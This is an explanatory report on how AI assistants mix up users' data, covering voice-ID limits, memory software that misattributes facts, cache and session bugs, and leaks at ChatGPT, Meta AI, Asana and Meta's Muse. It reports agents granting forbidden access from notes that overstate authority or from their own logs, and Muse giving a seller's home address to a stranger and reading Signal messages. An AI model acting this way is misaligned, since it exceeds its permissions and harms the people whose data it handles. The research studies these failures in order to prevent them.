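NIST bars voice comparison for this purpose. It allows other biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a security key, partly because a face or fingerprint isn't a secret. An assistant doesn't need to meet that standard to choose music, but the 9.83% error rate between relatives looks very poor when it is about to read out a diagnosis. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches, but the assistant would also fail to recognize Ana more often.

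### What Alexa+ and Gemini for Home reveal

Alexa+, the newest version of Amazon's assistant, uses voice recognition to protect only some information. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* explains that people with a voice ID can hear their own schedule and have reminders sent only to their phone, and that a household can limit purchases to members whom Alexa recognises. Users can also ask Alexa+ to remember almost anything, but Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* says that anyone using a device logged into the account can access these notes. One of its sample questions is "What do you remember about my mom's birthday party?", and the mother could ask about the party too if she used one of those devices.

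Failing to recognise someone can also be risky. Parents can create a voice ID for a child so that Alexa switches to a children's version when it hears that child. Amazon warns that Alexa will not apply the parental controls if it does not recognise the child's voice. The error rates for young children make this safeguard unreliable. Parents can instead turn on the children's version for the whole device, which then treats everybody as a child.

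Gemini for Home, Google's new assistant for smart speakers and displays, filters sensitive topics for guests as well as for children it recognises, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. This default is safer because a child it fails to recognise still gets filtered answers, unless it mistakes the child for an adult member.

Google also restricts "personal results", which include information from Gmail, Calendar and Photos. With Voice Match on, the assistant withholds one person's results from a voice it doesn't recognise as theirs. Turning Voice Match off also turns off personal results, but people can switch them back on. Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays* warns that anyone can then access them. Voice recognition doesn't protect what is already on the screen, so a smart display with personal results on shows upcoming calendar events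 to anyone nearby unless the user changes a setting.

Whoever manages the home can let guests and children search the home's camera history by voice, or limit this to people with Voice Match. According to Android Authority's *Google Home is getting faster, better with context* (2026), Gemini can also connect saved household details, such as a nanny's name, to questions about the footage. If guests are allowed to search, a visitor might be able to ask when the nanny left.

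A Google device won't read the owner's calendar to a guest whose voice it doesn't recognise, but Google says it may save the guest's activity in the owner's Google Account, where the owner can read it. An activity log isn't necessarily used to build memories that shape later answers, but a system that used it this way would risk attributing the guest's questions to the owner.

### What each safeguard costs

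Separate profiles prevent false matches only if people use the right one. Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App* explains that adults can share an Alexa account through their own profiles, without knowing the owner's password. This suits phones, which usually have one user, but on a shared tablet people have to remember to switch profiles. If Ben forgets, he gets Ana's memories, and if Ana uses the tablet on Ben's profile, the assistant won't know about her allergy. Creating new profiles also doesn't separate memories that a couple have already mixed together.

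While a guest mode is on, it prevents the assistant from revealing the owner's information or storing a guest's information as the owner's. Google's version withholds personal results and deletes the session's activity from the owner's account. ChatGPT has a similar option, an unpersonalised temporary chat, which neither uses existing memories nor creates new ones. Both modes also treat the owner as a stranger, a deliberate false non-match, so Ana will get no warning about penicillin if she uses either one.

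The bigger weakness of these modes is that somebody has to turn them on. Ben has little reason to do so when he picks up Ana's tablet, and Ana may not be there to remind him. Anyone can switch Google's mode off by voice, and users have to choose ChatGPT's unpersonalised option before the chat starts. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which ChatGPT may then use for memory.

Step-up confirmation means asking for further proof before a sensitive action. Alexa can require a spoken code for purchases, and an assistant could ask for one before revealing a diagnosis. The effect depends on whether the code is required in addition to voice recognition or accepted instead of it. As an invented example, suppose voice recognition mistakes another person for Ana 5% of the time and fails to recognize Ana 5% of the time. Suppose also that one in ten other people in the home knows her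 code, that she forgets it 2% of the time, and that the two checks are independent.

| Rule | Someone else gets in | Ana is refused |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 5% | 5% |
| Voice and code | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Voice or code | 14.5% | 0.1% |

Requiring both checks makes sense before the assistant reveals something as sensitive as a diagnosis. Ana would rarely notice the extra refusals, because the assistant would ask for both only before recalling sensitive information. Either check would be enough for her music playlists. A code spoken aloud in a kitchen will soon be overheard, so a prompt on Ana's phone would be more secure, though she may have left her phone upstairs.

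The strictest option is to keep memory off until the assistant has confirmed who is speaking. This nearly eliminates false matches, since only errors in the confirmation can cause them, but every request Ana makes without identifying herself becomes a false non-match. That would be a nuisance when she wants a restaurant suggestion and could be dangerous when she asks about medicines, unless the assistant asked about allergies first.

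The same rule could apply to storage. For the rest of that conversation, the assistant could use what an unidentified person says, but save it only after someone confirms whose it is. Ana would sometimes have to repeat herself, but fewer of her visitors' symptoms would end up in her profile.

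## Writing a fact down under the right person

Even when a service identifies the speaker correctly, the fact it saves may be about somebody else. People tell assistants about their mothers, managers and friends, often by first name only. A language model rewrites these remarks as short notes and must attach each note to the right person.

### From a remark to a stored note

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes memory software of the same name, which follows a typical procedure. After each exchange, a language model reads the latest two messages, ten earlier ones and a summary of the conversation. It picks out facts worth keeping and rewords them as short statements. For each new fact, the software finds the ten stored memories closest to it in meaning. The model then adds the fact as a new memory, uses it to update an old one, deletes an old one that the fact contradicts,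 or does nothing.

Two statements can be close in meaning and still be about different people. Suppose the memory store contains "Ana's mother is allergic to penicillin", and Ana mentions that she takes penicillin without any trouble. The model should add a second note about Ana, but it might mistake her statement for a contradiction and delete the note about her mother's allergy.

Other memory software builds a graph, in which each person, place or thing is an entity and the facts are links between entities. The software must then decide whether a name in a new message refers to an entity it already has. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, explain how their service does this:

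1. A model reads the new message and the four before it, and lists the entities in the new one. It always includes the speaker.
2. The software searches the graph for entities with similar names, and for matching words in their names and summaries.
3. A model reads these candidates along with the conversation and answers whether the new entity is a duplicate of an existing one.
4. If it is, the model writes an updated name and summary for the combined entity.

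This is record linkage, with a language model deciding whether two entities match. The search in step 2 serves as blocking, because the model only considers entities that the search returns. In step 3 the model returns only "true" or "false", so there is no match probability and no set of uncertain matches for a person to check.

### Two Sarahs

Suppose Ana's sister and her manager are both named Sarah. In March, Ana tells the assistant that Sarah is pregnant and wants only the family to know. Zep creates an entity for Sarah and puts the pregnancy in its summary. In April, Ana writes, "Sarah wants the budget by Friday." The search finds the existing entity, whose name matches exactly. If Ana has just mentioned her manager, the model will probably treat this Sarah as a different person. Otherwise it may merge the two, because the pregnancy in the summary gives it little reason to separate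 them.

The false match can then lead to other errors. Zep instructs the model to keep the most complete full name, so once Ana mentions her manager, Sarah Chen, the graph may show that Sarah Chen is pregnant. When Ana asks for help emailing her manager, the assistant might add congratulations. The merger can also hide true facts. Zep looks for contradictions and prioritizes newer information, so if the sister lives in Lisbon and the manager in Porto, it may mark the sister's address as out of date.

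The opposite error is to record one person as two. In one chat, Ana says that "my sister" is allergic to nuts. In another, she asks for a dinner menu because "Sarah is coming". Sarah is her sister, but "my sister" and "Sarah" look nothing alike, so the search may never suggest that they match, and the menu may include walnuts.

*Time and Space* (2026) calls this problem chronic because a person may be "mom" in one source and have a legal name in another, and the evidence connecting the two names may arrive months later. By then, the graph may already contain two entities for that person. Zep's published procedure compares new mentions with existing entities, so if Ana later writes "my sister Sarah", it may attach that mention to one entity and leave the other separate.

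Rasmussen and colleagues tested whether Zep answered questions about past conversations correctly. They did not report how often it merged or split people wrongly.

Some systems calculate a score instead of asking a model to decide. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) combines the similarity of the names, the other entities mentioned alongside them, and how close together in time the mentions are. This score resembles a match weight, but it becomes a probability only if someone calibrates it against known matches.

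A probability would let the assistant be more careful with some facts than with others. Suppose that when Ana writes only "Sarah", she means her sister 70% of the time and her manager 30%, and that she is nine times as likely to mention a budget when she means her manager as when she means her sister. The odds that the April message is about the manager are 30/70 × 9, or 27 to 7, a probability of about 79%. That is enough to set a reminder about the budget, but the remaining doubt is a good reason not to combine the two women's entries.

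### Memories nobody asked for

Most users don't choose which facts an assistant saves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined chat histories that 80 ChatGPT users had requested under European data protection law and then donated. Of them, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in total. Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a message containing a request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% on its own. A search for set phrases will miss some requests, but it would have to miss a great many for users to have requested most of the memories.

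Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, analysed a larger sample of 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6%. Of these memories, 703 (5.8%) identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a spouse or a coworker, and more than a quarter of users had at least one. Garimella used a language model to label the entries and describes the analysis as a first pass. Both audits covered ChatGPT's saved facts rather than its newer summaries of past chats.

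These results suggest that facts about relatives and colleagues usually enter memory without anyone deciding to save them. Ana may mention her mother's illness to get advice and never learn that the assistant saved it.

Neither audit reports how often ChatGPT attached a relative's fact to the user, but Dash and colleagues checked whether the memories followed from what users had written. A language model rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, one user wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The user may have been looking for a present for a brother. Some of the low ratings were probably too harsh, because the rating model could not see files users had uploaded.

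The paper also reports that 84% of memories are directly grounded in users' text, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the figure measures the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages or earlier memories. If Ana wrote "my mother is allergic to penicillin" and the assistant saved "User is allergic to penicillin", four of the five words would match, so the memory would score 80% despite attributing the allergy to the wrong person.

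### How rewording loses the speaker and the source

A note can also be about the right person but leave out who made the claim and how sure they were. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave memory software a casual remark that a fictional employee, Alice, had become an administrator. Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, turned all five versions of the remark into a flat statement of fact, while a control that stored the original words did not. When the remark included "probably", Zep created no flat fact for any of 12 fictional people. But when the remark attributed the claim to someone, Zep left out the attribution in all 12 cases, and it turned rumours into facts in 11 of 12.

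Kwon then had an agent use such notes to decide whether to grant Alice's requests for access. In one test, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session that the agent never saw. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests when it used Mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's. When the correction came up in the same conversation, both products recorded it and the agent did not wrongly grant any requests.

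Restoring the speaker's name to the note helped surprisingly little. Kwon tested several wordings of the same false claim on five models. The flat statement led to wrong grants in 81% of cases on every model. Adding that a user had said so reduced the rate to 47% on one model and barely changed it on the other four. "Probably" reduced it to between 0% and 40%, but four of the five models treated "reportedly" like a plain fact. Kwon invented these scenarios, so they show how the failure happens but not how common it is.

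Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, isolated the effect of a claim's source. They built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came from the user and in the other it came from a source that did not entitle the agent to act on it, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. They then tested seven methods of writing memories with each of seven models.

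In 48 of them, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source justified. The exception saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the software left out 74.0% of these claims, kept 8.2% with their status clear and kept 17.8% with too much authority. More than two thirds of the claims it kept therefore had too much authority. A low error rate may mean only that a model saves very little. When the researchers told a basic memory writer to keep the claim, the share with too much authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. When they also told it to record who made the claim and any sign of approval, the share fell to 9.9%.

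The researchers also gave notes directly to agents and counted how often the agents took a forbidden action, such as changing a customer's record because of a third party's report. The agents did so in 50.3% of cases when the note left out the source and in 40.5% when its text included the source. Adding a separate label for the claim's authority reduced the rate to 2.7%. In a complete system, where a model assigned the labels, forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none. The success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%, partly because the software had often failed to save the fact the agent needed.

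These labels separate what the user said from what the assistant or a tool said. They would not tell Ana from Ben on a shared tablet, because both write as "the user", and the policy in this test treated everything in that role as authorised.

An agent may mistake its own records for permission. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), a memory writer that read the agent's activity log created 171 permission records based only on that log, compared with 4 in a control.

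### Conversations with several people

In a group chat, the speaker and the person the information is about change from one message to the next. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory software on simulated workplace conversations. The best system answered 46.0% of questions correctly, while BM25, an ordinary keyword search, answered 43.2% and matched or beat most of the specialised products. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a simpler system had failed to answer.

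They identify two design problems that cause trouble in groups. Memory software uses a user's identifier to keep memory stores separate, but not to record who said what within a store. It also resolves disagreements by overwriting the older statement. If Ana wants the meeting on Monday and Ben wants it on Tuesday, the software may treat Ben's preference as a correction of Ana's.

One set of questions in the test uses terms whose meaning depends on who is asking, such as "token", which means a piece of text to one team and a login credential to another. The best score on this set was 37.7%. First names work the same way, since "Sarah" may mean her sister when Ana says it and his boss when Ben does, but the result is only indirect evidence about people who share a name.

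*SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records who made a statement separately from whom it concerns. For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", it saves Alice as the source and Bob as the subject. It also keeps the original messages. With one language model, it scored 47.9% on GroupMemBench, compared with 44.6% for keyword search and 21.6% for Mem0. With another model, it scored 42.7%, below keyword search at 46.2%. On two other group tests, it scored higher than keyword search with both models. Recording the speaker seems to help, but keeping the original words may matter just as much.

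Speech adds another source of error because the software must first identify the speaker. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) introduces VoxPolyBench, a test based on spoken group conversations over several sessions. It checks whether a system can identify who said something and to whom.

### Deciding who else can use a note

Some of what an assistant learns from one person, such as the fix for a common software fault, would help others. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) built MIXUA, a memory system that shares each note with one of four audiences: one user with one agent, one user with every agent, every user of one agent, or everyone.

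MIXUA first splits the record of each task into reusable and protected material, and two writers turn these into notes. The writer that handles protected material can write only to its user's own memory, so the design doesn't rely on a writer to recognise its own notes as private. The design still depends on the initial split, because private material placed on the reusable side could reach everyone.

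To test the system, the researchers created CrossLearnBench, in which simulated users work with seven agents on tasks such as fixing code. They planted private facts about each user in files that an agent might open. Each user stated preferences about documents, such as the date format, only in the first round. In the main test, with five users, agents using the versions of MIXUA still followed 80% to 90% of these preferences in later rounds. Agents using a single memory shared by everyone followed 11%, no better than agents with no memory. MIXUA also raised the success rate on tasks by 13 to 16 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for the single shared memory.

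Agents using MIXUA opened a planted file in 11% to 26% of attempts, but at most 0.02% of checks found a private fact in memory that other users could read. Three of the four versions had no such leaks in about 18,000 checks each. Preferences leaked more often, with 0.9% to 4.8% of checks finding one user's preference in another user's memory. A leaked preference for a date format could make the assistant format another user's documents wrongly, even if few people would mind a stranger knowing it.

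The results are encouraging, but each private fact in the test belonged to only one simulated user, and in real use, facts are often about several people. MIXUA also has no setting for a family or a team, so it must either withhold a shared fact from people who need it or make it available to everyone.

### Keeping the right name on a note

A complete note must name more than one person. If Ana says, "Ben thinks Mum is allergic to penicillin", Ana is the owner, Ben is the source of the claim, and their mother is the data subject. Different safeguards protect each of these details.

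The service should take each note's owner from the authenticated session. Ordinary code can attach the account number to every note, whatever the language model writes. This adds almost no overhead and stops the model from filing a note under Ben's account just because the text mentions him. But this method can't identify the person a note is about or distinguish between two people who share a login.

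Keeping the source with each note makes errors easier to trace. Zep's *Context Graph overview* explains that its graph links facts to the messages they came from, so someone who doubts that Sarah Chen is pregnant could find Ana's original remark about her sister. But the service then keeps more personal data, including details the short note left out.

A link to the source does not make the model more careful, though. Kwon got better results by telling the model to preserve doubt when writing the note, which cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% and left confident statements usable. Letting the agent check a reliable staff directory eliminated wrong grants on all three models tested. No such directory exists for facts about Ana's family, so the closest equivalent is to ask Ana.

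The software should also not merge two people just because they share a name. It could keep two entries for Sarah until it has other evidence that they are the same person, such as a surname or a relationship. Some people will end up with two entries, but joining entries later is usually easier than separating facts that the software has blended into one summary. The software could also record a possible link between the entries and use it only when being cautious takes little effort. For example, when Ana plans dinner for Sarah, the assistant could ask about nuts without deciding whether this Sarah is the sister with the allergy.

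User review can catch errors that no access check will find, because Ana knows which Sarah she meant. But few people will regularly check a list that the assistant mostly writes, and confirming every note would be tiresome. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved a memory about once every 11 prompts. Only 151 of the memories contained specially protected data, such as health or religion, so asking only about those would have meant one question in roughly 150 prompts. Ana can easily answer "Is the allergy yours or your mother's?" just after she has mentioned it, but months later, on a settings page, she may not remember which Sarah a note was about.

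## Caches, sessions and identifiers that cross accounts

A note can name the right person and the right owner and still reach the wrong account. For example, Ana logs in correctly, but the software that fetches her data returns Ben's. Websites had this problem long before AI assistants existed, and it has little to do with language models.

After Ana logs in, the server gives her browser a session token, a long code that the browser sends with each request so that she doesn't have to retype her password. The server uses the token to find her account and fetches what she needs, often from a cache. The same programs may be handling thousands of other people's requests at the same time. If one of those programs matches a request to the wrong person, a stronger password won't help, because the login has already worked.

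A fault can even give one user another user's session. In March 2021, the code-hosting site GitHub logged out all its users after finding a timing fault that had effectively logged a few people in as someone else. GitHub said the fault affected less than 0.001% of sessions.

Record linkage errors usually happen because two people's records look alike. A server fault can mix up people who have nothing in common except that they used the service at the same time, so comparing their details more carefully would not prevent the mix-up.

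### ChatGPT in March 2023

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT users began reporting that other people's conversation histories had appeared in their accounts, according to a news article by Paganini (2023). OpenAI took the service offline that day and published an explanation that Friday.

OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, the software it used to cache user information. Opening a new connection for every request would be slow, so the library keeps a pool of connections and reuses them. Each connection works like a queue, in which the server sends a request, reads the next reply and returns the connection to the pool. With Ana and Ben as the two users, the fault worked like this:

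1. The server sends a request for Ana's data.
2. Something cancels the request before the server has read the reply.
3. The connection goes back to the pool with Ana's reply still waiting in it.
4. The server uses that connection to request Ben's data, reads the first reply it finds, and shows Ben what belongs to Ana.

Usually this produced only an error, because the leftover reply was a different type of data from the one the server expected. But if the server had requested Ana's billing details and then Ben's, it would accept the leftover reply with Ana's details as Ben's, because the software checked the type of data but not whose it was.

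The bug had gone unnoticed because cancelled requests were rare. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, an OpenAI server change accidentally caused a spike in cancellations, and each connection then had a small chance of returning the wrong data.

Some users saw the titles of another active user's chats, and possibly the first message of a newly created conversation. OpenAI later found that the bug might also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, from 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. These details were the subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number, but not the full number.

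The 1.2% are subscribers whose details could have been shown to someone else, and OpenAI believed that the number whose details actually were shown was extremely low. Another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email, which contained only the card type and last four digits, or click through to "Manage my subscription" during those hours. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for the chat titles. It also said that the payment leak might have occurred before 20 March, though it had not confirmed any such case, so the problem may have lasted longer than nine hours.

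OpenAI and the maintainers of Redis fixed the library. OpenAI also added a check that cached data matches the user requesting it, searched its logs for messages that had reached the wrong person, and notified subscribers whose payment details might have leaked. The check is probably more valuable than the fix because it could also catch similar faults in other libraries.

This happened about a year before ChatGPT had persistent memory. People noticed because they saw a stranger's chat titles on their screens. If the same fault affected a cache of memories today, Ana's allergy could enter Ben's prompt without being shown to him, and he would see only a slightly odd answer about antibiotics.

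### Guessable numbers and a faulty connector

In July 2025, TechCrunch reported that Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security firm AppSecure, had found a flaw in Meta AI. When a user edited a prompt, Meta's servers assigned a number to the prompt and its answer. Hodkasia watched his browser's traffic, changed the number, and received someone else's prompt and answer. The server had identified him but did not check whether he was allowed to read the item he requested. The numbers were also easy to guess, so a simple program could have collected many people's prompts.

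Hodkasia reported the flaw to Meta on 26 December 2024. Meta fixed it by 24 January 2025, paid him $10,000 and said it had found no evidence of abuse. It did not say how many prompts could have been accessed this way. The shared memory service described earlier had a similar flaw, where an agent whose trust level was too low could get another group's entry by supplying the entry's identifier.

Asana, which makes project management software, told customers that a bug in its connector for AI assistants could have exposed their organisation's information to users in other organisations (UpGuard, 2025). The connector lets assistants such as ChatGPT search a company's tasks and discussions. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to other software. The bug appears to have been present from the connector's release on 1 May 2025 until 4 June, when Asana discovered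 it and took the connector offline.

The bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Each user's own access permissions limited the exposure, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another company's data. Asana confirmed that the fault was in its own code but didn't explain in its notice which check failed.

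Asana fixed the code, offered customers their logs, required them to reconnect manually and asked them to delete any data that belonged to another organisation. Deleting that data is harder when an assistant has processed it. The assistant may have mixed another company's deadline into a project summary and, if it has persistent memory, saved the deadline too. TechRadar therefore advised customers to review AI-generated summaries as well as access logs. A summary may also make a leak harder to notice, because the reader doesn't see the original task with an unfamiliar company's name on it.

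Asana lets customers on its top plans block individual AI applications from using the connector. Blocking an application limits how much a faulty connector can expose, but also takes away a tool employees may want.

### Meta's Muse and the links that were not secret

Muse is an AI agent that Meta released in September 2026. Users could share a conversation by creating a web page that anyone with the link could open. In October, the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 of these links without guessing any of them.

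This happened because Muse put the conversation's title and a random identifier in the hostname, the part of a web address that names the site. Before a browser opens a page, it looks up the hostname in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of sites. Some security companies record these lookups in searchable archives to help investigate attacks. So once anyone opened a shared Muse page, its complete hostname could end up in an archive, and Claroc needed only one query to retrieve the list.

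TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) reports that Claroc considered the identifiers long enough to resist guessing. Longer identifiers would still have appeared in the archive. Meta had also published instructions for search engines and AI crawlers not to visit the pages, but these don't restrict access or stop anyone from recording a lookup.

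Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were unremarkable, but the exceptions included a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review meant for a chief executive, and a calendar of employees' holidays. Another page was a to-do list containing a bank's fraud warning, part of an account number and transaction details, according to KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026).

The 6,800 figure is a count of hostnames, so it is a poor measure of how many private conversations leaked. Claroc did not contact the people involved, and some may have been happy for anyone to read their pages. Claroc found no evidence of misuse but couldn't rule out that somebody else had found the links. The archive would also have missed any page that nobody had opened, so the number of shared pages may have been higher.

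Claroc told Meta about the problem on 8 October and published its findings on 18 October. Two days later, after an enquiry from the news site Ars Technica, Meta said it would suspend sharing. KIberblick reports that none of 40 previously open pages worked when rechecked that day. The links may therefore have worked for up to 12 days after Claroc told Meta. The titles are still in the DNS archives, and a title such as "Loan application for Miller's bakery" (an invented example) can reveal a lot on its own.

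In this case, Muse's servers let anyone with the link read the page, and the link was not secret. The servers did not confuse one user with another. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg had promoted Muse as "built from the ground up for privacy and security". Shared Claude chats also turned up in Google searches in late July 2026, but those links had already been posted publicly somewhere, while a Muse link could leak after a single recipient opened it.

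Other complaints about Muse have different causes. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse gave a seller's home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. In *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), a Meta employee said that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. In both cases the agent was handling its own user's information, and the problem was what it read or passed on.

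Reuters reproduced part of the Signal problem with help from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On Android phones, Muse read messages through its notification permission. On Apple computers, it used accessibility tools and screenshots, while iPhones blocked the attempts. Employees also reported seeing bank balances that weren't theirs, but Reuters could not establish whether the balances were other people's or made up by Muse, according to InternetUA's *Проблеми з конфіденційністю. ШІ-агент Meta Muse може розкривати приватні дані користувачів* (2026).

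### When one user's answer is reused for another

An ordinary cache returns a stored item only if the new request has exactly the same key, the label the item is filed under. People rarely word the same question identically, so some AI services use semantic caching, which also reuses an answer when a new question is similar in meaning to an old one. Reusing an answer saves the time and expense of running the model.

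The software turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it with the model's answer. When a new question arrives, the software finds the stored question with the most similar embedding. If the similarity is above a threshold, the user gets the old answer. Otherwise the model writes a new one, and the software adds it to the cache.

This is a match decision, but it links questions instead of people. A false match, usually called a false hit, gives someone an unsuitable answer. A false non-match only runs the model unnecessarily. If an unsuitable answer causes $1 of harm and running the model costs $0.01, Tepping's rule is to reuse an answer only when the probability that it is suitable exceeds 1/1.01, or about 99%.

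A similarity score of 0.99 does not mean a 99% probability that the stored answer fits the new question. "Trains from Lisbon to Porto" and "Trains from Porto to Lisbon" contain the same words and may have very similar embeddings, but they need different answers. A larger cache is also more likely to contain a question that is misleadingly close to the new one, just as a guest's voice is more likely to match someone's in a larger household.

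*GPT Semantic Cache* (Regmi and Pun, 2024) tested a cache on several categories of questions. The cache reused an answer for 61.6% to 68.8% of questions, depending on the category, and more than 97% of the reused answers suited the new question. If a service reused answers for 65% of its questions and 3% of those answers were wrong, about 2% of all questions would get a wrong answer from the cache. The rate could be quite different elsewhere, because it depends on the similarity threshold and on how many questions look alike but mean different things.

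### Limiting false hits

A single similarity threshold suits some questions badly. "What is the capital of Portugal?" has few similar questions with a different answer, while a question about a train timetable may have hundreds. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes a cache that records, for each stored question, how similar later questions were and whether the old answer would have been correct for them. The cache uses this record to estimate the probability that reusing the answer is correct at a given similarity.

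The operator chooses δ, the highest error rate it will accept. When p is too low, the cache doesn't always refuse to reuse the answer. It runs the model with some probability r and reuses the old answer the rest of the time. The method treats a newly written answer as correct, so an error happens only when the cache reuses an answer that is wrong. The probability of this is (1 − r) × (1 − p), and keeping it at or below δ requires:

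r ≥ 1 − δ / (1 − p)

Suppose the operator accepts errors in 2% of requests. If p, the probability that the cached answer is correct, is 99%, the cache can always reuse the answer, because it will be wrong only 1% of the time. If p is 95%, the cache has to run the model for at least 60% of such requests, and if p is 50%, for at least 96%. Each new answer also shows whether the cached one would have been correct, which improves the next estimate of p. The method uses a deliberately low estimate of p because it may have only a few observations.

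In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, vCache kept errors within the chosen limits and outperformed caches with a fixed threshold. The guarantee depends on the model used to estimate p, and on later questions resembling earlier ones. A cache that had learned from customers' questions about deliveries might do badly on the day a company changed its returns policy.

The limit is also an average over all requests. It might be acceptable for 2% of users to get an imprecise answer about train times, but not for 2% to get somebody else's medical details.

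### Identical questions, different people

Ana and Ben both type, "Which antibiotic can I take for an infected tooth?" The assistant has a record of Ana's penicillin allergy, so it tells her to avoid penicillin and explains why. If the cache compares only the questions, it will match Ben's to Ana's and give him her answer, including her allergy. If Ben asks first, the result could be worse, because Ana might receive his recommendation of amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin.

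Raising the threshold would not prevent either mix-up, since the similarity is already at its maximum. Questions about "my appointment" or "my manager" have the same problem. vCache might learn from fresh answers that the right answer to such a question differs between users, but it might already have given some users the wrong answer by then.

Many AI providers also use prompt caching, which is less dangerous in this respect. It saves the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. The model still writes a new answer for each prompt, so Ben would not receive Ana's, but he might infer from a fast reply that another customer had recently sent the same text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used response times to detect caches shared between users at seven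 providers, including OpenAI. Such inferences require deliberate probing and careful timing, so prompt caching is unlikely to cause an accidental mix-up.

### Keeping data in the right account

The simplest protection for a cache is to include the user's account number in every key. If Ana's answer is stored under her number, a search under Ben's can't return it, however similar their questions are. The key should also change when her memory does, or the cache could keep returning an answer from before she mentioned an allergy. For businesses, the key may also need to include the tenant and the user's current permissions, so that an employee who loses access to a project also loses access to cached answers about it.

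Caching saves much less computation when each account has separate keys. If 1,000 people ask the same question, the model runs once with a shared cache and 1,000 times with separate caches. Separate keys also don't prevent leaks between people who share a login.

Keys containing an account number would not have prevented the ChatGPT incident either. The server could request the right item and then read a reply meant for someone else. To catch this, the service has to compare the owner named in the reply with the user who made the request, as OpenAI now does. It can also close a connection after a cancelled request instead of returning it to the pool. Both measures add little overhead, although opening new connections takes some time, and a user whose reply fails the check must wait for a retry.

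An assistant should compare the data's owner label with the current user before adding the data to the prompt. Once a model has turned Ana's record into a sentence in Ben's answer, there may be no label left to check. Even an early check fails if the cached item never had a label, which is another reason for ordinary code to attach one when the service first saves the item.

Random identifiers make guessing harder. An identifier with 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even if a service held a billion items and someone tried a billion identifiers per second, finding one item would take about ten trillion years on average. But identifiers can also leak, because people forward links, and browsers and servers record them. The server should check permission whenever someone requests a private item, even if the identifier is correct. Hodkasia would have got nothing from changing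 a number if Meta's server had done this. The random identifier is useful as a second defence, in case a programmer forgets the check on one page.

Shared links are harder to secure because they are meant to let other people in. KIberblick advises developers to keep titles out of web addresses and put the identifier after the hostname, where a DNS lookup won't include it. For real protection, it recommends requiring a login or using links that expire or that the owner can revoke. A login would make sharing less convenient, since the recipient might need an account to read a holiday plan. An expiry date is less inconvenient, but it doesn't protect the page while the link still works.

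A service can also keep private answers out of shared caches. Websites have long done this by marking pages "private" so that shared caches don't store them. For an assistant, the safest test is to check what went into the prompt. If it included Ana's memories, files or email, the answer should go only into her own cache, even if it looks harmless. Ordinary code can apply this rule without using a language model to judge whether the text is sensitive. The rule also has to cover what people type, because someone may mention a colleague's pregnancy in a question.

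Such a rule leaves little to share when the assistant adds memories to almost every prompt. A service could recover some of the savings by answering general questions, such as the capital of Portugal, without using memories. It would first have to decide which questions are general, and the question about antibiotics looks general even though the right answer depends on whether the person asking has an allergy.

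## Searching a store that holds many users' memories

An assistant may have thousands of notes but can fit only some of them into a prompt, so it searches for the ones that seem relevant. The search ranks notes by how well they match the question, and in a shared store the best match may be another user's note, even if every note names the right person and carries the right account number.

### Two patients with sore knees

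Most memory search uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that semantic caches use to compare questions. The software compares a new question with the stored notes and adds the most similar ones, perhaps five or ten, to the prompt.

Suppose Ana and Ben are patients at a clinic whose assistant pools its notes. Ana once asked about taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the assistant saved two notes about her. Later, Ben asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?" In this example, each embedding has three numbers, which measure how much a text is about painkillers, knees and stomachs. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple meaning. The embedding of Ben's question is (0.8, 0.6, 0). To score a note, the software multiplies each number in the note's embedding by the matching number in the question's embedding, then adds the products.

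| Owner | Note | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
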